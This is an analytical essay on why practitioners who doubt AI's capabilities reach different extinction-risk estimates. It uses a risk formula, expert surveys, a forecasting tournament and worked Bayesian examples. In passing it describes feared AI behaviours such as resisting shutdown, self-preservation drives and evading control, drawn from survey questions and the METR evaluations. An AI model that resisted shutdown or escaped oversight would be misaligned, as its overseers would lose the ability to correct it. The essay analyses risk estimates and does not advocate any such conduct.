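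The threshold for a catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, and a very expensive software failure could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the 21% is not close to an estimate of the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, which is still only about a tenth of the world's population. The tournaments' estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

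The 21% may also be too high as an answer to the survey's question. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The experts were also not told to assume that general AI would not arrive, so some may have counted scenarios in which it does.

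Since extinction would also be a catastrophe, r_N is the product of two probabilities:

r_N = c × k

Here c is the probability that AI short of general intelligence causes a catastrophe with more than a million deaths by 2100, and k is the probability that such a catastrophe kills everyone. If c is 20% and k is 1%, r_N is 0.2%, the value in the worked example. Other invented values give these results:

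| Chance of a catastrophe (c) | r_N if k is 0.1% | r_N if k is 1% | r_N if k is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

A practitioner can therefore put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and the chance of extinction at one in 2,000, if she believes that k, the chance that a catastrophe would cause extinction, is about 0.1%. RAND's study supports a low value for k, since it found that extinction would take a deliberate and sustained effort. Her position would be inconsistent only if she concluded that AI is safe because extinction is unlikely.

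*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives a reason to make k larger. It argues that smaller harms from AI could build up and set one another off, causing an existential catastrophe without a single decisive event. For instance, a cyberattack could weaken hospitals before a plague, and the plague could bring down governments that were keeping a war from spreading. Treating each route separately would miss this. But AI that falls short of general intelligence needs people to run its power stations and replace its chips, so a collapse would also gradually disable the AI systems causing it, though survivors might still face hunger and war.

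### Why unreliable AI can be dangerous

If AI generalises as unreliably as Marcus argues, superintelligence is less likely, but accidents are more likely wherever people depend on AI. Such a system would be least trustworthy in unusual situations, such as a military crisis or a failing power grid. Marcus is both sceptical of today's AI and worried about it.

Unreliability protects people from some attacks. In the novice trial, AI users lost time to answers that looked plausible but were wrong. An attacker who relies on a system with a 1% error rate will fail 63% of the time if the plan needs 100 correct steps in a row. But an electricity company that lets the same system make 100 decisions has the same chance of at least one mistake, and one mistake may be enough to cause a blackout.

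The danger also depends on how much people trust the system. Nobody would let a program that fails half the time run a power grid, but one that fails once in 10,000 decisions might run it for months without trouble, long enough that its operators stop checking its work and forget how to run the grid themselves.

An accident is less likely than a deliberate attack to kill everyone, because it has no goal. Suppose a skeptic starts with c at 20% and k at 1%, then decides that AI is less reliable than she had thought. She might raise c to 40% because she expects more accidents, and lower k to 0.25% because a smaller share of catastrophes would be deliberate. Her r_N falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, even though her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a million people doubles.

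## Do practitioners who doubt AI's capabilities give lower extinction estimates?

The formula implies that a practitioner who doubts that AI will become very capable should usually give a lower extinction estimate than a colleague who agrees with her about everything else. Real practitioners disagree about many things at once, so surveys are needed to check whether skeptics do give lower estimates. The available surveys suggest that capability skeptics are somewhat less worried, but that worry is more closely tied to beliefs about control. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved 12 years earlier, but their median estimate of extinction risk did not change.

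### Which beliefs go with worry

Field's survey goes furthest in relating the two kinds of belief. These are the average ratings for statements about capability, control and risk, where 5 means strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
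| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers are the least skeptical about capability and the most worried, but they also disagree with their colleagues at least as strongly about the off switch, so the comparison can't show which belief explains their worry. People who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to become safety researchers. Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since all the group's averages are multiples of one-seventh. The industry averages similarly suggest 14 respondents.

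Comparing academics with industry staff gives slight evidence against the link. Industry staff disagree more with the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about, but are also more inclined to call the risks overstated. This could be because they are more likely to see future AI as a tool. But with so few answers, a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

Field also drew a network of respondents' beliefs, linking two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The network includes the beliefs that risks are overstated and that AIs will be tools, trust in the off switch, and the expectation that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. It also includes preferences about when to build AGI and the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but it does not include doubt about existing paradigms.

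That absence doesn't prove that the doubt is unrelated to worry, since a weaker correlation could have fallen below the cutoff. But it is what you would expect if many people who doubt current methods also expect someone to replace those methods. As the earlier calculation showed, their estimates for 2100 can be almost the same as those of people without the doubt.

According to Field, the statement that AGI is too far away correlates highly with other beliefs. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement, so asking only for a date would give a cleaner test.

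He also suggests that many practitioners are skeptical about risk because they don't know the arguments. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, tended to agree less that risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

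It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people read more about it. Field had his respondents read a short passage about AI, either a vivid warning or an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed in either case. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the arguments would change many minds.

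The survey's biggest limitation here is that respondents were never asked for a probability of extinction. One who puts it at 5% could say that the risks are overstated because she keeps hearing 50%, while another who puts it at 1% could disagree because his colleagues all say zero.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 also asked about both capability and risk. Playtech reports that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Since 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 15% of the sample must doubt current methods and still find such a risk at least somewhat plausible.

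### Earlier dates and steadier risk estimates

In several rounds of surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers to estimate when there will be a 50% chance that HLMI (machines better than people at every task) exists. The surveys also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
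| 2022 | 2059 | 5% | Not given here |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2022 figures are the ones first published in Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (A later paper puts the date at 2060.) The 2023 risk figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a public event about AI risk using an adapted version of the question. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average, which suggests how much the answer depends on who is asked. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

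Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved by 12 years, but the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. The date then moved by five years, and the median risk estimate doubled to 10%. If beliefs about capabilities drove risk estimates, the larger change in dates should have had the larger effect.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three wordings. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 51% of respondents across all three gave at least 10%. Combining the 2023 results in the same way gives about 47%. A rise of four or five percentage points in the share of the sample giving at least 10% was therefore probably enough to double the median.

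There is also no good reason to expect the date of HLMI to matter much, because the question sets no time limit. A practitioner who moves her forecast from 2060 to 2042 should leave her answer unchanged, unless she thinks an earlier arrival gives people too little time to prepare. One version of the question, added in 2023, set a limit of 100 years, but both dates fall well within it. Grace and colleagues report that 41% of those who received this version gave a chance of at least 10%, against 47% for the version without a limit.

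Beliefs about superintelligence should matter more. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that, within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in both 2022 and 2023, which suggests researchers became a little less inclined to expect a stall near human level. Over the same period, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI stayed at 5%.

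Two questions in the 2023 survey give a further reason for caution. In one, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In the other, they were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. A capability skeptic should give a lower answer to the direct question, because she thinks the dangerous machines may never exist. But on average, respondents gave 9% to the extremely bad outcome in the first question and 16.2% in answer to the direct one.

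The format may explain this. Someone who has to spread 100% over five boxes may put less in the worst box than she would if asked about it alone, and the direct question also mentions disempowerment. It is harder to defend the 2022 medians of 10% for extinction from loss of control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI in general, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be the more likely of the two. Different people received the two questions, but the difference is as large as the rise in the median between 2023 and 2024. With that much noise, doubt about AI's capabilities would need to have a large effect on the estimates for it to be visible.

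Even if forecast dates for HLMI and risk estimates closely matched across survey rounds, that wouldn't show that one caused the other. Each round had different respondents, and the same events could have changed both answers. ChatGPT's release, for example, showed researchers that AI was improving quickly and also started a public argument about AI's dangers. It would be better to survey the same researchers over several years, or to compare the risk estimates of those who expect HLMI early with the estimates of those who expect it late.

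The closest published evidence is a comparison by region. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Grace and colleagues report that these researchers gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. When told to assume that HLMI will exist, however, all the groups gave the extremely bad outcome a median of 5%. Different beliefs about capabilities would produce this pattern, since the groups agree about how dangerous HLMI would be but differ about whether and when it will exist. But the regions differ in many other ways, and medians can easily jump between 5% and 10%, so this is weak evidence that beliefs about capabilities explain the difference.

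Working in a company rather than a university seems to make little difference, as AI researchers in both groups gave a median of 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. As with familiarity in Field's survey, either the thinking or the worry could have come first.

### An argument that lasted eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger to work out together why they disagreed. For eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

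Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remained or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. This definition is much closer to extinction than AI Impacts' is, because it excludes outcomes in which many people survive but lose all power. The concerned group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

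Doubt about capability would have to be extreme to explain a gap that large by itself. If the concerned group was certain of superintelligence by 2100, its r_S was 20%. A skeptic who accepted that r_S would need a P(S) of 0.6% or less to reach an extinction estimate of 0.12%, even if nothing short of superintelligence carried any risk. If the concerned group was less than certain, its r_S was higher and the skeptic's P(S) would have to be even lower.

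At least some of the skeptics expected AI to become very capable in the end. One wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". They could still have had a very low P(S) for 2100 if they were almost sure that this would take more than 77 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute did find that the groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in all relevant fields. But it also found three disagreements that concern the conditional risks: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

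The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or leave people with lives they themselves consider very bad. A disagreement about timing would produce this result, because a machine that arrives in 2300 would count towards the thousand-year estimate but not the estimate for 2100.

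However, the Institute changed both the outcome and the time horizon. A skeptic who thinks that killing the last few thousand people is nearly impossible could easily accept a 30% chance of harm well short of extinction. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask about extinction over a thousand years, or about the broader harms by 2100.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical disagreement of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Even alarming news about capability therefore seems unlikely to settle the argument soon.

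The release of a more capable model can even lower someone's extinction estimate, if it leads them to expect a stronger response to the risk. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the greater attention that politicians and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

The size of the gap is limited evidence about practitioners because of how participants were selected. The Institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and only two were experts in a relevant field. Staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the effective altruism movement referred the experts in the concerned group. An earlier tournament, which prompted the project, had a broader selection. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38%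 for extinction from AI by 2100 and its AI experts gave 3%, a difference of about eight times, compared with more than 160 times between the two camps.

### What researchers say worries them most

In a University College London survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries were asked to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and AI alignment and control for another 4.0%.

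Some of the more common answers came from people who sounded like capability skeptics. The public's misunderstanding of AI accounted for 5.4%, and hype for another 5.1%. One respondent in the misunderstanding category complained that people don't recognise that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Only 1.0% worried that progress might slow down.

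Karanam concludes that researchers are not preoccupied with human extinction. The survey supports that, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely. Each respondent named their biggest worry, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. When AI Impacts asked about possible dangers one at a time, many more researchers expressed concern about powerful AI. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% said AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 46% said the same of a scenario in which powerful AI has badly set goals, and 43% of one in which it causes a catastrophe.

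The results also depend on who answers. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that AI would advance in secret, and a person can have both worries without expecting AI to kill anyone.

### LeCun, Marcus and two researchers who fear superintelligence

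Knowing what a practitioner thinks about AI's capabilities is not enough to predict their extinction estimate. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article from SMARTmania, describes interviews with current and former AI laboratory staff about the dangers of superintelligence, which the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Even if both men were certain that superintelligence is coming, their estimates could differ by a factor of five. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and admits that they are not representative.

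Yann LeCun is the most prominent practitioner with a very low estimate. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put his P(doom), an informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, below 1%. LeCun expects human-level AI to come by a route other than language models, so his contempt for them alone doesn't explain his low estimate.

The worked example shows how much of his estimate has to come from somewhere else. With its conditional risks, the total falls to 1% only if the chance of general AI by 2100 is about 11% or less, which would be a strange belief for someone who has founded a company to pursue a new route to it. If he instead accepted the example's probabilities for N, H and S, along with its r_N and r_H, he would need an r_S of about 1.3% in place of 10%. (All these inputs are invented, and LeCun gave no horizon.)

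His argument that developers will build and refine guardrails fits the lower r_S. His doubt about language models explains why he isn't afraid of the current ones. He is confident that the machines he wants to build will be safe because he expects developers to be able to control them, so evidence that guardrails fail in planning systems should worry him more than another impressive language model.

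Gary Marcus also doubts that today's methods are enough, but he sees their unreliability as a reason to worry. Most accidents it could cause would be far less severe than extinction.

The respondent to Field's survey who ruled out AGI from neural techniques also combined doubt with worry. They immediately warned that people can deploy AI where it doesn't belong, for example by letting a neural network drive a car.

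## What if a practitioner holds several doubts at once?

Few practitioners are certain of just one doubt. One might assign a small probability to "never", a larger one to a stall near human level, and most of the remaining probability to a long wait. She can combine these into one estimate of extinction risk with a weighted average, as in the original formula, provided that no two of them can both be true. Although the arithmetic is simple, she could easily divide the possibilities badly.

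### Counting the same doubt twice

People often expect general AI to take decades because they think current methods will level off, so these two doubts overlap. Suppose a practitioner gives levelling off a 60% chance. If it happens, she is 90% sure that general AI won't arrive by 2050, because researchers will need to find a new method. If it doesn't, she gives so long a wait only a 15% chance. Her probability of no general AI by 2050 is then

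0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6

and with the worked example's risks, her extinction estimate for 2050 is 3.2%.

Now suppose she treats the doubts as separate obstacles. She gives levelling off and a long wait a 60% chance each, reasons that general AI can arrive by 2050 only if both doubts are wrong, and multiplies 0.4 by 0.4 to get 16%. Her estimate of extinction risk falls to 1.4%. She has mistakenly counted levelling off twice, because her 60% for a long wait already included its effect.

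A practitioner with several doubts can avoid double-counting them by first asking whether current methods will level off, and then asking when general AI would arrive if they do and if they don't. Arguments for a single doubt need the same care. A shortage of data, the cost of computing and unreliable generalisation are all reasons to expect levelling off. If all three persuade her, she should raise the probability of levelling off rather than discount the extinction risk three times.

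### A worked mixture

A skeptic might divide her belief about 2100 as follows. The probabilities are invented, and the risks come from the earlier calculations for each doubt.

| Possibility | Probability | Risk by 2100 if true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI never comes | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02 points |
| AI stalls near human level | 30% | 0.8% | 0.24 points |
| General AI comes late, and people use the time well | 40% | 2.8% | 1.12 points |
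| None of these doubts holds | 20% | 6.2% | 1.24 points |
| Total | 100% | | 2.62 points |

Levelling off has no row because it affects the risk by 2100 mainly through the date when general AI arrives.

Her total is 2.6%, and almost half of it comes from the last fifth of her belief. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much room she leaves for being wrong. If she changes that share and keeps the other three possibilities in proportion, she gets these results:

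| Chance that none of the doubts holds | Total risk by 2100 | Share of the total from this possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | None |
| 5% | 1.9% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 29% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 47% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 71% |

The 6.2% risk in the last row of her mixture already includes some doubt, since it allows a 20% chance that no general AI appears by 2100, perhaps because of war or regulation, and a 20% chance that AI is still near human level. If she means that superintelligence will certainly arrive unless one of her doubts is right, keeping 6.2% would be another way of counting a doubt twice. She should use 10% instead, which makes her total 3.4%.

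The 2.8% for a late arrival assumes that three extra decades make superintelligence much safer. If they don't, that risk is also 6.2%, and her total rises from 2.6% to 4.0%. So about 1.4 of the 3.6 points between her estimate and the original 6.2% come from confidence that people will use the time well, not from doubt about capability.

An average can also hide how uneven the possibilities are. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% but argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.2% and 10% sure that it is 20% has an average estimate of about 2.2%. She most likely lives in a fairly safe world, but she can't be sure of that, so the average is still the right figure for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking, although the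 spread is more useful for deciding what to investigate.

### Updating on new evidence

Suppose that she sees evidence four times as likely if none of her doubts holds as it is under any of the other possibilities. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the 20% by four and leaves the other figures alone, which gives 10, 30, 40 and 80. These add up to 160, so she divides each by 1.6 to bring the total back to 100%:

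| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 6.25% |
| Stalls near human level | 30% | 18.75% |
| Late, with the time well used | 40% | 25% |
| None of these doubts holds | 20% | 50% |
| Total risk by 2100 | 2.6% | 4.0% |

Few pieces of news would justify a factor of four. A high score on a benchmark that developers could practise for might justify a factor of 1.5, because such a score would also be fairly likely if current methods were close to their limit. That would raise her total to only 2.9%.

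No evidence of this kind can take her above 6.2%, the highest risk in her mixture. To go further, she would have to change her mind about how dangerous capable AI is. Real estimates can move a lot more than hers. The blogger Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, had published an estimate of 3.38% just over a year earlier. As a single update, that would take evidence about six times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. (Nobody knows such a probability to two decimal places.)

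Someone who starts with a probability of exactly zero can't update, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity, expects AI to start improving itself within a year but puts the risk of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that competition and the need to pay for data centres will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He hardly doubts AI's capability, so his estimate rests entirely on that argument and makes no allowance for the argument being wrong.

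### When one doubt replaces another

Skeptics often respond to a failed prediction by moving to a different doubt. That can be reasonable, because evidence against one possibility raises the probability of all those that remain. But one remaining possibility is that none of the doubts is correct, so skeptics should also consider that more likely than before.

Suppose that general AI arrives in 2030. "Never" and "late" have both failed, which frees half of the skeptic's belief. If the arrival is no evidence either way about a later stall, the other two possibilities keep their ratio of three to two. A stall rises to 60% and "none of these doubts holds" to 40%. With general AI certain, the risk is 1% if AI stalls and 7.75% if it needn't, so her total is

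0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 7.75% = 3.7%.

If she instead moves all the freed belief to a stall, she gets

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 7.75% = 2.35%.

The practitioner would then be less worried than she was before general AI arrived, even though two of her doubts had just been proved wrong. Unless she has new evidence that AI progress will stall, she is only protecting her conclusion.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander makes a similar accusation against Pinker, a psychologist, saying he doubted further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and again in 2022 and 2023. The examples in the 2022 debate included questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one, which GPT-3 failed and GPT-4 answered. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument for any particular limit.

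An opponent chose these examples, and they don't refute Pinker's general argument that every intelligent system is good at only some problems and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. A system could add trophies correctly and still have those limits, so its earlier failure to add them was weak evidence for the argument. Alexander is right that someone who has repeatedly put the limit just above the current model should now spread her belief over much higher limits, including some above human level.

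If a doubt doesn't depend on the latest model, a disappointing model shouldn't strengthen it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, meet this standard. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers that if disappointment with GPT-5 had drawn them towards the thesis, they might not have understood it. A skeptic's second doubt is also more credible if she stated it, with its own reasons, before the first one failed.

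The same standards apply to people who expect AI to transform the world soon. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, argues that they should lose some but not all of their credibility if nothing dramatic happens in 2027. If one forecaster gave such a transformation a 30% chance and another gave it 1%, a quiet year would be only 1.4 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first, while a transformation would be 30 times as likely under the first.

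### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject three ways a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. The remaining option is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters of AI extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

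A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it comes from forecasting more ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate tiny risks, and no one could tell from her record.

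They republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND similarly calls such forecasts "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions.

The objection is convincing against anyone who presents a figure like 2.6% as a measurement. But the calculation here only checks whether the mixed skeptic's beliefs are consistent. If she accepts the probabilities and risks in the first table, she can't also say that the total risk is 0.1%.

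Refusing to give a number also doesn't remove the need for a judgement. Suppose a law would cut extinction risk by a tenth, and its drawbacks are worth accepting only if the cut is at least 0.2 percentage points. The law is then worth passing only if the risk is at least 2%. A government with no estimate still has to decide whether to pass it, and its choice will assume that the risk is either above or below that threshold.

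Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They object only to the use of these probabilities in public policy, and they recommend measures that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Preferring such measures is a good principle when the options work about equally well, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a burdensome measure that would help only if the risk is high.

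Narayanan and Kapoor make their own judgements about the risk. In their 2024 essay, they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader, Aryeh L. Englander, replied that if forecasts are so unreliable, they can't be confident of that either. Their *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) describes warnings of extinction as sincere but "simply wrong", and argues that governments spend far too little on protection against other catastrophes. These views may be correct, but they too are about events without close precedents.

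In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes a compromise between giving one number and giving none. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank. Someone who goes by the visible sides might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three, though it could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure the Belief and the higher one the Plausibility, and the gap between them comes from ignorance of the hidden sides.

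Lohn therefore suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. An expert who gives a probability of 25% might have a lot of evidence or almost none, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe in either case. One new experiment should change her estimate far more if she has almost none. Lohn's method shows that difference, but it doesn't help in deciding what to do when nearly everything is plausible and hardly anything has evidence behind it.

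### Questions that reveal the doubt

Short statements of skepticism rarely make clear which doubt a person holds. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz describe fears that future AI will resist being shut down, and quote the AI researcher Oren Etzioni as saying "We are very far away." He could mean far from general AI, from machines that resist their operators, or from machines that can kill millions of people. Narayanan is explicit in Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, where he says that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics" and that it's the effects of AI on the world that will take decades.

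Asking what would change someone's mind doesn't always help. When an interviewer asked Ramez Naam what evidence would make him stop favouring many widely available AIs, he answered that he would have to believe that a model by itself could pose a material extinction risk (Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, reprints the interview). That names a conclusion, not an observation that would lead him to it. More specific questions work better:

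1. Could any machine, built by any method, do the full range of human intellectual work? Only a practitioner who answers "no" means "never".
2. If laboratories kept improving today's methods, including reasoning models and tools, would they reach general AI? If not, how long would it take to find a method that could? The first answer reveals a belief in levelling off, and the second shows how much it matters for 2100.
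3. What is the chance that general AI exists by 2050, and by 2100? Someone whose doubt is about timing will give a low figure for 2050 and a much higher one for 2100.
4. If general AI arrived tomorrow, how much better than the best human experts would AI be in 20 years? "Not much" indicates a belief in a stall near human level.
5. If superintelligence existed, how likely is it that people could keep it under control? A confident answer indicates control optimism, not a doubt about capability.
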